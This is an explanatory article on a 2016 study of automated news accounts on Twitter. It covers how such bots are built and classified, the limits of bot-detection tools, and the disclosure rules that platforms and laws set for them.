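# "News Bots" by Tetyana Lokot and Nicholas Diakopoulos: a study of automated news accounts on Twitter

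## What the study asked and how it found 238 news bots

A news bot is an automated social media account that helps spread news and information. Some news bots post a headline and a link whenever a particular website publishes an article. Others post entries from a public database, such as earthquake readings, or answer requests for a weather forecast. By the mid-2010s, many news bots were running on Twitter, which was renamed X in 2023.

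*News Bots* (Lokot and Diakopoulos, 2016) examined 238 automated news accounts on Twitter. Tetyana Lokot was then a doctoral candidate, and Nicholas Diakopoulos an assistant professor, at the University of Maryland's Philip Merrill College of Journalism. Their article appeared online in 2015 and then in *Digital Journalism*, volume 4, issue 6, pages 682 to 699, dated 17 August 2016. They wanted to know how people were using news bots and how automation might change the media environment. As a practical aid, they also sorted the accounts by input, processing, output and purpose, and offered the result as a "design space", a set of choices open to anyone who builds a bot. A designer needs to know the range of possibilities much more than how common each one is, and this matters a good deal when interpreting the sample.

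The article treats news bots as an extension of robot journalism, or automated journalism, which is the use of software for journalistic tasks such as writing, selecting or analysing news. Diakopoulos, writing for the European Journalism Observatory, gave the example of Automated Insights, an American company whose software was producing 3,000 reports on company earnings per quarter for the Associated Press. Such software needs clean, well-structured data, which it turns into sentences. A news bot may do the same, or it may only pass on links.

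"Social bot" is a broader term than "news bot", and authors define it differently. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) defined a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media while trying to emulate, and possibly alter, their behaviour. But it also counted simple news feeds as social bots, though such feeds hardly try to emulate people. It is easier to use the term for any partly or fully automated account, harmless or deceptive, so that every news bot is a social bot. *Broker Bots* (Mittal, 2014), a master's thesis from Delhi, used "news bot" only for accounts that repost tweets from important news sources or tweets containing news-related keywords. Lokot and Diakopoulos's definition also includes bots that draw on websites and databases outside Twitter.

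### How a program posts to Twitter

While a person posts by typing into a website or an app, a bot connects through the platform's application programming interface (API), a set of addresses to which a program can send requests, such as to publish text from an account or return the latest posts that contain a certain word. Most large platforms have an API. According to MediaWell, a project of the Social Science Research Council, programs can usually post content and change a profile through an API, and on Twitter they could also access other users' data.

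Suppose someone wants an account that follows one local newspaper. The newspaper's website may well offer an RSS feed, a file in a standard format that lists its newest articles. *On Controlled Change* (2025), a study of generative AI and journalists' authority, calls automatic collection from such feeds a cornerstone of robot journalism, but points out that a feed is not a bot. The bot is the program that downloads the file every few minutes and compares the entries with those it has already posted. When it finds a new one, it takes the headline and link and trims the text to Twitter's limit (140 characters at the time). It then sends the tweet to the API with the credentials for posting from that account, and nobody has to look at the tweet before it appears.

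By 2014 the owner did not have to write the program either. Mittal found that bot owners were moving to web services such as IFTTT and dlvr.it, where a user sets up a rule such as "if this feed has a new item, post it as a tweet". So it took little skill and little money to run a simple news bot for a tiny audience.

Twitter limited accounts to 1,000 posts a day through the API, or about one every 86 seconds, and could block or suspend accounts that broke its rules. The rules were mostly directed at spam, such as duplicate posts across several accounts and aggressive automated reposting. But under the rules, an account's updates also should not consist mainly of links, and many news bots existed to post links. In Mittal's data on the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, 83 per cent of the tweets from bots contained a link.

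### What earlier research had looked at

Most researchers who studied bots in these years studied them as a threat. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (2016), which also proposed categories for harmless bots, noted that an earlier taxonomy had covered mainly malicious ones. Ferrara and colleagues described concerns typical of the field. During the 2010 American midterm elections, bots had posted thousands of tweets linking to websites with fake news, to support some candidates and smear others. Other bots served a market in fake followers. Ferrara and colleagues thought the new danger of astroturfing, the practice of faking a grassroots movement, was the false impression that many people endorsed a piece of information, whether or not it was accurate.

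Much of the technical work aimed to detect such accounts. In 2011 a team at Texas A&M University set up Twitter accounts that posted only gibberish, reasoning that no human would want to follow them. Thousands of accounts did, and these turned out to be bots that followed strangers indiscriminately to gain followers of their own. The data later helped train *Bot or Not?*, a public detection tool released in 2014, which learned from about 15,000 examples each of bots and humans. Such data is useful for recognising bots that try to build a following, but less clearly useful for recognising a feed that posts local headlines and follows nobody.

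The benign bots got less attention, and the evidence on whether they really were benign was mixed. Ferrara and colleagues warned that even useful bots can spread rumours, and cited work which found that false accusations after the Boston bombing had circulated mostly because bots reposted them without checking. Mittal studied the same event and found the bots' behaviour reassuring. He took the 200 accounts that had tweeted most about the bombing and had three people label each one. All three agreed that 97 were bots and that 17 were not. They did not all agree on the other 86, which shows how hard it is to recognise a bot from outside. He then followed three rumours. None of the 97 bots reposted the first, two reposted the second, and one reposted the third, a hoax about charity donations that users had shared 28,350 times.

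Mittal attributed his result to the bots' use of trustworthy sources. Twitter had verified 12 of the 15 accounts they mentioned most, but only 14 per cent of all the accounts they mentioned, which weakens his explanation. His result also covers only very active accounts that three people could agree on, so less conspicuous bots may have behaved as badly as Ferrara and colleagues feared.

Little earlier research dealt with bots in news. The most direct precedent was *Bots or journalists?* (2015), in which Anders Olof Larsson and Hallvard Moe collected links from Twitter to a series of media outlets in Sweden and Norway over six months and concentrated on the most active accounts. Some of these accounts were more or less automated, so anyone who uses the number of shared links to measure a news site's popularity among readers will count some links that no reader chose to share. Larsson and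 Moe urged both researchers and people in the industry to deal with bots more explicitly. They asked how bots affect the measurement of news sharing and left open what the bots did for their followers.

Research on scholarly communication had reached a similar point. Haustein, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Tweets as impact indicators*, noticed that between 69 and 81 per cent of papers in high energy physics had at least one tweet, a suspiciously high share, and traced it to accounts that automatically announced every new preprint within an hour or so of the daily update. The accounts were a convenience for physicists and a nuisance for anyone who counts tweets to measure a paper's influence. A systematic analysis of the types of automated account was lacking, they wrote. They meant in scholarship, but the same was true of news. When *Trial Promoter* (2016), a paper on publicising medical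 research, listed the contexts in which people had studied bots, the one work it cited under journalism was Lokot and Diakopoulos's article. (The list was not complete, since it left out Larsson and Moe.)

### Why useful bots

In his article for the European Journalism Observatory, Diakopoulos acknowledged reports of harmful bots that manipulated trending topics during Mexican elections and drowned out dissent in Russia. But he and Lokot were more interested in bots as "positive purveyors of news and information", and in whether such accounts could do journalism in the public interest.

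Before the study came out, Diakopoulos worried in a July 2014 blog post, *Diversity in the Robot Reporter Newsroom* (Diakopoulos, 2014), that if news organisations all came to rely on one company's writing software, their output would grow alike. He wanted "thousands of artisanal news bots" instead, each made for a particular community and perhaps with its own editorial intent, and an open-source platform to make them easier to build. The accounts that he and Lokot went on to study included a feed of news for northern Georgia, in the United States, and another for people interested in survival and preparedness, and a newspaper would struggle to justify an editor for either.

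This starting point was a reasonable corrective to a literature focused on spam and propaganda. But because Lokot and Diakopoulos searched for accounts that spread news, and were interested in what such accounts might be good for, their study does not estimate how many bots deceive people.

### How the sample came together

According to the American Press Institute's summary of the study, Lokot and Diakopoulos first picked out 60 news bots by hand, using Google and Twitter searches. They then developed an algorithm that identified another 178, bringing the total to 238.

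The two searches found different sorts of accounts. The bots that Lokot and Diakopoulos found by hand tended to be commentary bots, which add something to the original material. One of them spliced BuzzFeed headlines together for laughs. The automated search more often found bots devoted to a subject such as politics or business, or to a niche that the news media seldom cover, such as Shakespeare. This is probably because people write about funny or pointed bots, which makes those bots easier to find through Google, but see nothing to write about in a feed of business headlines.

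Combining the two methods suited a survey of what exists, because either alone would have missed much of the variety. But it makes any percentage for the whole sample hard to interpret, because the percentage depends on how many accounts each search contributed. If, hypothetically, half of the hand-picked bots and a tenth of the others were commentary bots, commentary bots would make up about 20 per cent of the 238. Had the manual search supplied 178 accounts and the algorithm 60, at the same rates, the share would be about 40 per cent, even with no change in the bots on Twitter.

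According to the American Press Institute, Lokot and Diakopoulos cautioned that their analysis did not cover all bots, since nobody can survey every news bot, and they presented it as a snapshot of the variety in their sample. No list of news bots exists from which to draw at random. Twitter estimated at the time that about 8.5 per cent of its accounts were automated in some way, but that figure does not separate news bots from other automated accounts.

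Automated accounts also don't reliably identify themselves. For a study published in 2018, the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, searched 140,545 Twitter profiles for the word fragments "bot" and "automat". It found only 636 profiles that contained either one, fewer than one in 200, and some of those belonged to people. A researcher who looked only for self-declared bots would find a small and probably unusual group.

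Pew's study also shows that measuring how common bots are requires a sample that includes human accounts, which a collection made up only of bots lacks, however large it is. Pew's researchers started from a list of 2,315 popular websites, gathered roughly 1.2 million tweets linking to them from English-language users over about six weeks in the summer of 2017, and used a detection program called Botometer to estimate which accounts were automated. They found that suspected bots had posted 66 per cent of the links to popular news sites. That figure depends on how well Botometer tells bots from people, and it counts links rather than accounts, so one bot that posts often can count as much as many people who rarely post.

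The 238 accounts can establish that certain kinds of bot existed and how they worked, which requires only one well-described example of each kind. Lokot and Diakopoulos released their raw data, including the list of accounts, as a downloadable spreadsheet for other researchers, so anyone who doubted how they had classified a bot could look it up.

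## How a news bot works: sources, processing, posts and purpose

Lokot and Diakopoulos's design space has four dimensions: inputs, algorithms, outputs, and intent or function. "Algorithm" here means any steps, however trivial, that turn the input into a tweet.

Diakopoulos also used the scheme in teaching. Students in his course at Maryland had two weeks to design and build a Twitter news bot, and they began by brainstorming from a table of options. He published the table in *Peda(bot)gically Speaking*, an OpenNews article about the course. The table is a teaching version that draws on research on news bots, so its categories may not exactly match those in the journal article.

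| Dimension | Options in the classroom table |
|---|---|
| Input | database or archive; other websites; RSS feeds; other tweets; replies to tweets; other Twitter accounts; hashtags |
| Algorithm | analysing; augmenting; curating or aggregating; generating; reacting or responding; rebroadcasting |
| Output | commentary; geo-specific; niche; topical |
| Intent or function | accountability; breaking news; critique or opinion; discovery or investigation; entertainment; informing; service |

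### Where the information comes from

Most bots whose sources Lokot and Diakopoulos could identify relied on one or more websites, according to the American Press Institute. @TCEurope posted articles from TechCrunch Europe, a technology news site. @North_GA combined RSS feeds from several news outlets in northern Georgia, according to Online Journalism Blog's *2016 was the year of the bot*. If a site has no feed, the program has to download the web page and extract the headline from the layout. This technique, called screen-scraping, may stop working whenever the site changes its design.

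Four of the seven inputs in the table lie inside Twitter. Bots that use these inputs search for other people's tweets instead of articles, as @clearcongress did with tweets from members of Congress. Lokot and Diakopoulos found such bots less common than those that used websites, but Mittal found the reverse among 26 bots that had been active in more than one of the five disasters and attacks he studied. Nine reposted tweets from particular accounts, eight searched for keywords, two picked up whatever was popular, and only seven used material from outside Twitter. The difference probably comes from the samples. Mittal started with the accounts that had tweeted most about each event, and a bot that reposts every tweet containing "Boston" will easily post more than one that waits for new newspaper articles.

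Databases were also a less common input, but some of the bots that used them were among the least like a news feed. @stopandfrisk used records of police stops from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU). According to Animal New York, a local website, there were 685,742 stops in New York in 2011, and the account posted one every five minutes. At that pace, posting the whole year's stops would take about six and a half years. Each tweet gave the date, the person's age, the borough, the reason for the stop and whether police had found a weapon, which they did in about one per cent of stops.

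A database also limits what a bot can report. According to the NYCLU, officers were supposed to fill in a form for every stop, by hand until 2017, and someone then typed the details into a police database. A tweet that gave "furtive movements" as the reason for a stop therefore repeated the officer's account, and the bot could not report a stop if nobody had filled in the form.

### What the program does with it

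Many of the bots gathered items from several sources, for instance every story that mentioned a certain place. Others rebroadcast items on Twitter from one source, such as the discussion site Reddit. Lokot and Diakopoulos found fewer bots that analysed data or reacted to other users.

This is largely because of the tools available at the time. In Mittal's data on the Boston bombing, 11,405 of the bots' 44,071 tweets came through Twitterfeed, a service like IFTTT and dlvr.it. But these services couldn't pick out the interesting figure in a government report, so anyone who wanted a bot to do that usually had to write the code.

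Replying to users is difficult because the program has to interpret what they typed. According to Mittal, @BBCWeatherBot dealt with this by requiring users to write the account's name, then a place and a time. The bot answered with the weather for that place and time.

The remaining two options, augmenting and generating, are hard to distinguish. Augmenting presumably means adding something to an existing item, as with a bot that suggested changes to headlines written in the passive voice. Generating means composing a new text, as @stopandfrisk did when it turned a database row into sentences. @DrunkBuzzfeed, which spliced BuzzFeed headlines together, could fit either category.

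The programming behind a joke like that can be very simple. In *New Twitter bot*, Kazemi (2013) described how his similar account, @TwoHeadlines, works. The program opens Google News, picks a section and a topic at random, and takes a headline that names the topic. It then picks a topic from a different section and replaces the first topic's name with the second's. A headline about a phone company might become one about a football club. The program doesn't check whether the result is funny, so some of the tweets won't be.

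### What appears on Twitter

Three of the four output types describe what the posts are about. Topical bots covered a subject, geo-specific bots covered a place, and niche bots covered a beat that the news media generally do not. @BadBluePrep, the feed on survival and preparedness, was a niche bot. Whether a bot is niche or topical depends on newspapers as much as on the bot, since a subject becomes a niche when newspapers stop covering it.

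Commentary is a different kind of category because it describes what a bot adds to its material, so a bot can offer commentary and also be topical. @cybercyber did both by drawing attention to news stories that overused the word "cyber".

Commentary bots were easier to find by hand. The automated search, which did not depend on anyone having written about an account, mostly found niche and topical bots. These may be the most common kind, since a commentary bot needs an idea and usually some code. If so, the automatically found accounts better represent what most news bots posted, while the hand-picked ones are more useful for seeing what an inventive builder could do.

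### What the bot is for

The great majority of the bots aimed to inform the public. Accountability and breaking news were less common purposes. This result is less meaningful than it seems, because almost any feed of headlines informs somebody, and a bot with no other obvious aim would naturally be labeled as "informing."

A bot's purpose lies in its rules rather than in a separate component like a feed or a database. Students in Diakopoulos's course had to translate their intentions into rules, such as filters and thresholds. For example, the accountability bot @yourrepsonguns reposted only those politicians' tweets that mentioned firearms or related terms. With a list of words about farm subsidies instead, the same code would make a bot for a different public.

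Diakopoulos gave a later example in his book *Automating the News* (2019). Amateur plane-spotters run sensors around Geneva's airport, and @GVA_Watcher posts whenever the sensors pick up a plane registered to an authoritarian regime. The program only has to match a signal against a list, but a person has to make the political judgement about which governments belong on it.

A bot's function can also differ from its builder's intent, which makes it awkward to pair the two as "intent or function". John Emerson built @NYTAnon, which flagged anonymous sources in the *New York Times*, expressly for accountability, but Diakopoulos wrote for the European Journalism Observatory that he "wouldn't yet call it" accountability. The function of @stopandfrisk is easier to see than its intent. None of the sample tweets that Animal New York printed criticises the police, but a follower who reads "No weapon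 is found" dozens of times a day will draw a conclusion that no single tweet states. Lainna Fader, an editor at *New York* magazine whom the Online Journalism Blog quotes, thought bots were useful because of this obsessive repetition.

### From a Treasury file to a tweet

@Treasury_io, one of the few bots in the sample that analysed data, shows how the four parts fit together. It was part of Treasury.IO, a project by csv soundsystem, a New York collective of journalists and programmers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Treasury.IO* (2014), the project began in 2012, when Cezary Podkul, a data journalist at Reuters, described a problem with the US Treasury's daily statement of its cash and debt. Anyone could look up what the government had paid in salaries on a given day, but comparing days meant opening one report after another.

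This was hard to automate because the Treasury published the figures as PDFs or as plain text in which a program finds each number by counting characters from the left. These positions varied, and the names of spending programmes sometimes changed. Most of the work therefore went into a parser, a program that reads such files and puts their contents into a consistent form.

OpenNews' *Introducing Treasury.IO*, which members of the collective wrote, describes the daily routine. The Treasury posted its new statement at 4 p.m., and the system downloaded it shortly afterwards. The parser then separated the individual lines, standardised their names and added the figures to a database that went back to 2005. Finally, the Twitter bot sent the database a set query, such as the total spent on a programme so far this year, and put the answer into a ready-made sentence.

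On 13 October 2013 the bot tweeted that the government had spent "105% more on food stamps than on NASA this fiscal year". For tweets like this, the program chose two items at random from a list of 39. The bot's makers made editorial decisions, though routine-looking ones, when they drew up this list and reworded the Treasury's labels, so that "Defense Vendor Payments" became "military contractors".

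The program divided the larger amount by the smaller and multiplied by 100. If it was already using that formula in October 2013, the figure of 105 per cent meant that food stamps had cost 1.05 times as much as NASA, or 5 per cent more. "105% more" would mean slightly over twice as much. A mistake like this in a template is repeated in every tweet that uses it.

The comparison was also weak because the Treasury lists federal salaries on a separate line rather than under each agency, so the NASA figure left out its staff's pay. The makers documented this and other quirks for users of the database, but followers on Twitter saw only the sentence and a link.

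In the classroom table, @Treasury_io would have a database as its input, analysing as its algorithm, a topical output and informing as its purpose. The program also generated text, so its algorithm could be listed as generating, and its purpose could be accountability because it reports how the government spends public money.

### Changing one choice

A builder could keep the Treasury database but change the algorithm from analysing to reacting, so that anyone who tweets "Medicare" at the account gets the latest figure back. The bot would then be a service. If the builder instead limited the output to railway pensions and railway unemployment insurance, the bot would be a niche feed for railway workers. For accountability, the bot could post only when payments to military contractors passed a certain level. Replacing the Treasury's statement with a city's accounts would change the input but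 also make the output geo-specific, so the four choices are not fully independent.

Owners sometimes change such choices on a live account, so any classification of a bot holds only for the date on which someone examined it. @Warframe_BOT had aggregated news during one of Mittal's five events, but by the time he monitored it in 2014, it was posting alerts for a video game and its owner had deleted all the earlier tweets.

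Choosing one entry from each row of the table gives 7 × 6 × 4 × 7 = 1,176 combinations. Some make little sense, such as a breaking-news bot whose only input is replies to its own tweets. The total also excludes bots that fit several categories in the same row, such as @stopandfrisk, which is both topical and geo-specific. Allowing one or more entries per row gives more than 15 million combinations. The figure of 1,176 is useful mainly for showing how few of the possible combinations the standard headline feed covers.

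### Other ways of sorting bots

Mittal's four ways to build a bot (from popular tweets, keywords, chosen accounts or outside content) cover part of the input row in more detail. He also listed six types from earlier research: explicit bots (which declare that they are bots), implicit bots (which do not), social bots, retweet bots, news bots, and cyborgs (which a human curates). That list mixes several criteria. A weather bot that declares itself and answers questions is both explicit and social, and there is no rule for choosing between the labels. Lokot and Diakopoulos avoided much of this confusion by asking about each dimension separately.

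*On Profiling Bots in Social Media* sorted accounts by behaviour, using tweets from Singapore in early 2014. Broadcast bots send information to a general audience, consumption bots collect material for personal use, and spam bots post malicious or aggressively irrelevant content. Four volunteers labelled 589 bots and found 313 consumption bots, 171 broadcast bots and 105 spam bots. One consumption bot belonged to a woman who used IFTTT to gather things she wanted to read. The news bot scheme does not separate personal from public use, so an account that collects technology headlines for its owner could have the same entry in every row as one that collects them for the public.

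Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) wrote *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* for policymakers after the scandal over foreign manipulation of the 2016 American election. They thought a definitive list of bot types was unworkable and proposed three sets of questions instead. These cover structure (how the system operates), function (what it does on the platform) and use (what people want to achieve with it and what social effects it has). What Lokot and Diakopoulos call "function" is closer to "use" in this scheme. Gorwa and Guilbeault cited the news bots article as evidence that automated accounts can also serve journalism.

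The four dimensions do not record whether an account runs by itself or keeps a person involved, which is one of Gorwa and Guilbeault's questions about structure. The distinction is hard to draw for news accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault asked whether a broadcaster's account that tweets automatically, with occasional human oversight, is a bot or a cyborg. Mittal told the people who labelled his accounts not to count human-curated ones as bots. Yet @FintechBot, one of the five bots he later studied in detail, was partly curated by its owner, according to its profile.

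Deception is the more serious omission. A website could pose as a local newspaper and publish invented stories about a candidate, while an account tweets every one of them. The account's input would be a website, its algorithm rebroadcasting and its output topical. Judged from the tweets alone, its purpose would be to inform. @TCEurope would have much the same entries. This is not a problem for an honest builder deciding what to make, who has no need for a category of fraud. It is a problem for someone deciding which accounts to remove, who would do better to start by asking whether the account identifies itself as a bot or impersonates a person, a question Gorwa and Guilbeault put under function.

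## What news bots disclose about themselves

The owner of a news bot can disclose that a program does the posting, who runs the program, where the information comes from, and how the program selects or alters it. An owner can disclose any of these without the others, for example by labeling an account as a bot and explaining nothing else. The name @TCEurope suggested that the feed's source was TechCrunch Europe, but it didn't show whether TechCrunch or an enthusiastic reader ran the feed.

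Two reports conflict on Lokot and Diakopoulos's main finding about disclosure, which is how many bots reveal their sources. According to the American Press Institute, they could not identify the sources of 45 per cent of the 238 bots, or about 107. But Diakopoulos wrote for the European Journalism Observatory that "only about 45%" of the bots provided their sources, which means about 131 did not.

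Both reports could be correct. A bot may never state its source but link to the same website in every tweet, which would let a researcher identify the source. If about a tenth of the bots did this, 45 per cent would have stated their sources and another 45 per cent would have had sources that could not be identified. It is more likely that someone reversed the figure, and Diakopoulos's version may be the more reliable one because he was describing his own study. In either case, more than a hundred of the bots did not tell followers where their information came from.

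Neither report gives a rate for the other three disclosures, though Lokot and Diakopoulos named algorithmic transparency and accountability among the limits of news bots. Mittal noted in 2014 that bots that identified themselves as bots often gave their makers' Twitter handles too, but he did not count how many did.

### Why each omission matters

News bots should disclose that they are automated mainly because readers may otherwise assume that a person read a reposted rumour and found it believable. If a bot reposts every tweet containing "Boston", nobody made that judgement, and ten reposts of the rumour by such bots are no better evidence than one.

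The owner's name matters most when something goes wrong, because a reader who spots an error like @Treasury_io's "105% more" needs to know whom to tell. The name can also reveal an interest that changes how readers see the feed, such as when a shop that sells survival equipment runs a feed of survival news.

Readers need the source to judge whether a claim is credible. Followers of @stopandfrisk, for instance, had to know where the database came from to discover that they were reading police officers' own accounts. Readers can also check the source for later corrections, since a simple feed will not change its old tweets.

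The selection rule is the easiest of the four to overlook. The program behind @yourrepsonguns finds tweets by looking for words on a list, so it can miss a politician who discusses guns in other words. A follower who never sees that politician in the feed might wrongly conclude that the politician has said nothing about guns.

Without these facts, readers also have difficulty assigning responsibility. If a bot reposts a false accusation, the person who first wrote it and the bot's owner, who chose that source or keyword, may share the blame, but a reader who knows neither can only complain to the platform.

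### A statement from the builder

Diakopoulos described in OpenNews how students in his course at Maryland had to write an "algorithmic transparency disclosure" for the bots they built. They had to decide what people would need to know about a program with deliberately chosen goals and rules to keep trusting it.

For @Treasury_io, a disclosure statement could name csv soundsystem as the owner and link to the Treasury's daily statement. It could add that the program picks two of 39 items at random and that the NASA figure leaves out salaries. Knowing that the figure leaves out salaries would help a reader more than the word "bot", but the explanation would hardly fit in a Twitter profile, so the owner would need a separate page.

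The exercise shows that disclosure can be part of designing a bot, but not whether readers use the disclosures, because the course had no way to keep the students' bots running continuously for an audience.

### Can software find the bots instead?

If owners don't disclose that an account is automated, software might infer it. In *Bots in the Twittersphere*, the Pew study of links to popular websites, Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018) used Botometer, which scores an account from 0 to 1 based on more than 1,000 features, such as when it posts and whom it follows. They counted every account that scored at least 0.43 as a suspected bot.

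Under this rule, suspected bots posted 66 per cent of the links to popular news sites and 89 per cent of the links to sites that mainly compile other sites' stories. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 per cent of the news links, while the 500 most active humans posted 6 per cent. Suspected bots posted 75 per cent of the links to news sites without a contact page, compared with 60 per cent of the links to those with one. A reader who finds an error through a bot's link to a site without a contact page may be unable to report it to either the site or the account that posted the link.

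Before relying on the tool, Wojcik and colleagues tested it on 100 accounts they had labelled by hand and found that a threshold of 0.37 worked best. At that threshold, 82 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool caught 86 per cent of the bots. On 206 accounts labelled by other researchers, its best accuracy was about 78 per cent. Twitter later suspended flagged accounts at 4.6 times the rate of the others, but this is weak evidence that the tool works, because Twitter also suspends people and doesn't suspend bots that follow its rules.

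Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, checked accounts that Botometer had flagged as bots. They took every 1,500th account from a list of 197,971 suspected bots, which came from a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 132 accounts in this sample, 11 no longer existed. For the other 121, they read the tweets, looked for unusual timing and tried to identify the owners. People ran 116 of these accounts, with no sign of automation. The owners included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization.

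The other five used some automation, all of it harmless. One posted new articles about pit bulls through IFTTT, and another retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. Both would fit Lokot and Diakopoulos's definition of a news bot.

The share of flagged accounts that are bots depends partly on how common bots are. Suppose a detector catches 86 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 10 per cent of people. If 500 of 1,000 accounts are bots, it flags 430 bots and 50 people, so about nine in ten flagged accounts are bots. If only 50 are bots, it flags 43 bots and 95 people, so most of the flags are wrong. To set a sensible threshold, a researcher has to know roughly how common bots are, which is often what the study is meant to find out. Gallwitz and Kreil call this circular reasoning.

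Their result does not apply directly to Pew's 66 per cent. Automation is probably more common among accounts that post links to popular websites than among accounts that mention vaccines, but Pew's threshold was lower than the vaccine study's 0.5, so it counts more people as bots. Botometer also misclassifies many journalists. In tests in May 2019, it classified 17.7 per cent of Reuters journalists and 35.9 per cent of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. The 66 per cent is therefore a rough estimate that could be much too high or much too low.

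It could be too high or too low, because the tool also misses bots, even those that are open about being automated. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it classified 60.7 per cent of the bots collected by Botwiki, a bot directory, as human. In *Tweets as impact indicators*, the tool's predecessor rated only three of the accounts that announce physics preprints as more likely to be bots than people. Other users' judgments are not a good substitute either. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a large study of Twitter users accusing others of being bots, warned against naively using these accusations to train or test detectors.

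Owners who intend to deceive will not label their accounts honestly, so detection is still needed. According to the University of Bergen, Diakopoulos wanted platforms to build forensic tools into the software that journalists use, to flag suspicious accounts. But even a perfect detector would supply only the first of the four disclosures. It could show that @North_GA was a bot, but not who owned it, which feeds it used or how it chose stories.

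### What platforms ask for

In 2020 Twitter announced that certain bots would have to state that they were automated and name the person behind them, according to Telangana Today. Twitter then tested a label and offered it to all bot owners in February 2022, according to Engadget's *All Twitter bot accounts can now include a label* (2022). The label had a robot icon, the word "Automated" and a link to the owner's account.

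Adding the label was voluntary, but Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it* reported that labelled bots would escape audits. That seems a generous reward for disclosing so little, since the label can be accurate even on a feed of invented stories.

X now requires the label on automated accounts that use its API. The profile must also state that the account is a bot and who operates it, and the owner must link it to an account that a person manages. These rules cover ordinary news bots, since X's examples of permitted automation include scheduled news posts and updates from RSS feeds. It is less clear how consistently X applies the label rule. In *About automated account labels*, X calls the label compulsory but also says it appears once an account accepts an invitation to a test group. X adds "Automated by" and the owner's handle to a newer type of bot account,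 which is created through the developer tools.

Bluesky, a rival social network, is less strict. AT Protocol's *Build an Agent*, a guide to the technical system behind the network, recommends that owners add a "bot" label to the profile, but not that they name themselves or their sources. Bluesky's *Bots* says that accounts that post at regular intervals are welcome. Its one requirement is that bots interact only with people who have tagged them.

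Sources disagree about whether bots on Mastodon must disclose that they are automated. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mastodon's code of conduct requires bots to tick a box marking them as automated, describe their purpose and name their owner. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* describes ticking the box as merely polite. The likely explanation is that Mastodon's many separately run servers set their own rules, so a news bot's duties depend on where its owner registers it.

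None of these platforms requires a bot to name its sources or explain its selection rules. A personal proposal for Bluesky's protocol, *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, goes somewhat further. Its sample entry for an AI account lists the operator, model, purpose, capabilities and limitations, and states that a person reviews the account's reports before submission. This is close to what Diakopoulos asked of his students.

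### What the law requires

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about a message's content to influence a purchase or a vote. An owner who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law does not cover ordinary news bots because their owners have no such aim. It might cover a bot that tweets invented stories about a candidate, but the owner could comply by writing "bot" in the profile and keep posting the stories.

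Gallwitz and Kreil cite this law and Germany's 2020 media treaty as responses to a danger they consider unproven. The German rule requires a label on automated posts only if the account looks as though a person runs it. Both laws are mainly about impersonation. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017), which cites Lokot and Diakopoulos's article, sorts bots by their intent and by how closely they imitate people. A typical news feed is harmless and barely imitates a person, which helps explain why the two laws miss most news bots.

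Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies more directly to journalism. Anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificial. This duty does not apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A separate provision requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Under the Act's timetable, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for some companies, but only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI output.

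These duties would probably not apply to most of the bots in the 2015 sample. The Act does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, which should exclude both a headline feed and @Treasury_io's fixed sentences. That exclusion would not cover a bot that uses a language model to summarise each article. If the bot posts the summaries without anyone checking them, its owner would find it hard to claim the editorial exception.

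| Rule | That it is automated | Who runs it | Sources | Selection or alteration | Ordinary news bot covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's label, 2022 | voluntary | shown with the label | no | no | yes, if the owner opted in |
| X's current rules | required | required | no | no | yes |
| Bluesky | recommended | no | no | no | yes, as a recommendation |
| Mastodon, as Radivojevic and colleagues report it | required | required | no | purpose only | yes, though servers may differ |
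| California | protects the owner from liability | no | no | no | no |
| AI Act, Article 50 | when people interact directly with AI | no | no | that AI generated or altered the text | only if it uses AI |

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, argued that even a duty to say "I am a bot" could conflict with the American constitution's protection of free speech. They saw bots as a new medium that can inform, entertain and criticise. For some artistic bots, not knowing whether a person is speaking may be part of the work. They also thought disclosure laws were poorly suited to their stated goals and could give private companies and other governments a framework for censorship.

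Their most practical objection concerns enforcement. A label does not name anybody, but if the authorities accuse an account of being an unlabelled bot, its owner may have to give up anonymity to prove otherwise. According to Gallwitz and Kreil's findings, 116 of those 121 accounts belonged to people, who would have had to prove that they were human if a regulator had relied on Botometer.

One reply is that a label adds a fact without changing the message, and American courts have long allowed governments to require plain factual statements in advertising. This argument works well for the commercial half of California's law but less well for the half about elections, because political speech gets stronger protection. Another reply is that the law applies only to intentional deception, so artists and hobbyists don't have to disclose anything. That answers much of the objection, but it also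 excludes nearly all news bots from the law.

The objection is stronger against requiring bots to name their owners. @GVA_Watcher reports on aircraft registered to authoritarian regimes, and someone running a similar account inside one of those countries would have good reason to stay anonymous. The owner could still disclose the bot's sources and selection rules, so readers could check the tweets without knowing who ran the account.

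### Do labels make people trust a bot more?

Twitter expected its label for automated accounts to increase trust. In *The secret world of good bots*, the company reported research in which people found content more trustworthy if they knew more about who was sharing it, starting with whether the account was human or automated. Twitter described some of this research as preliminary, and it had a commercial interest in promoting the label.

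In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

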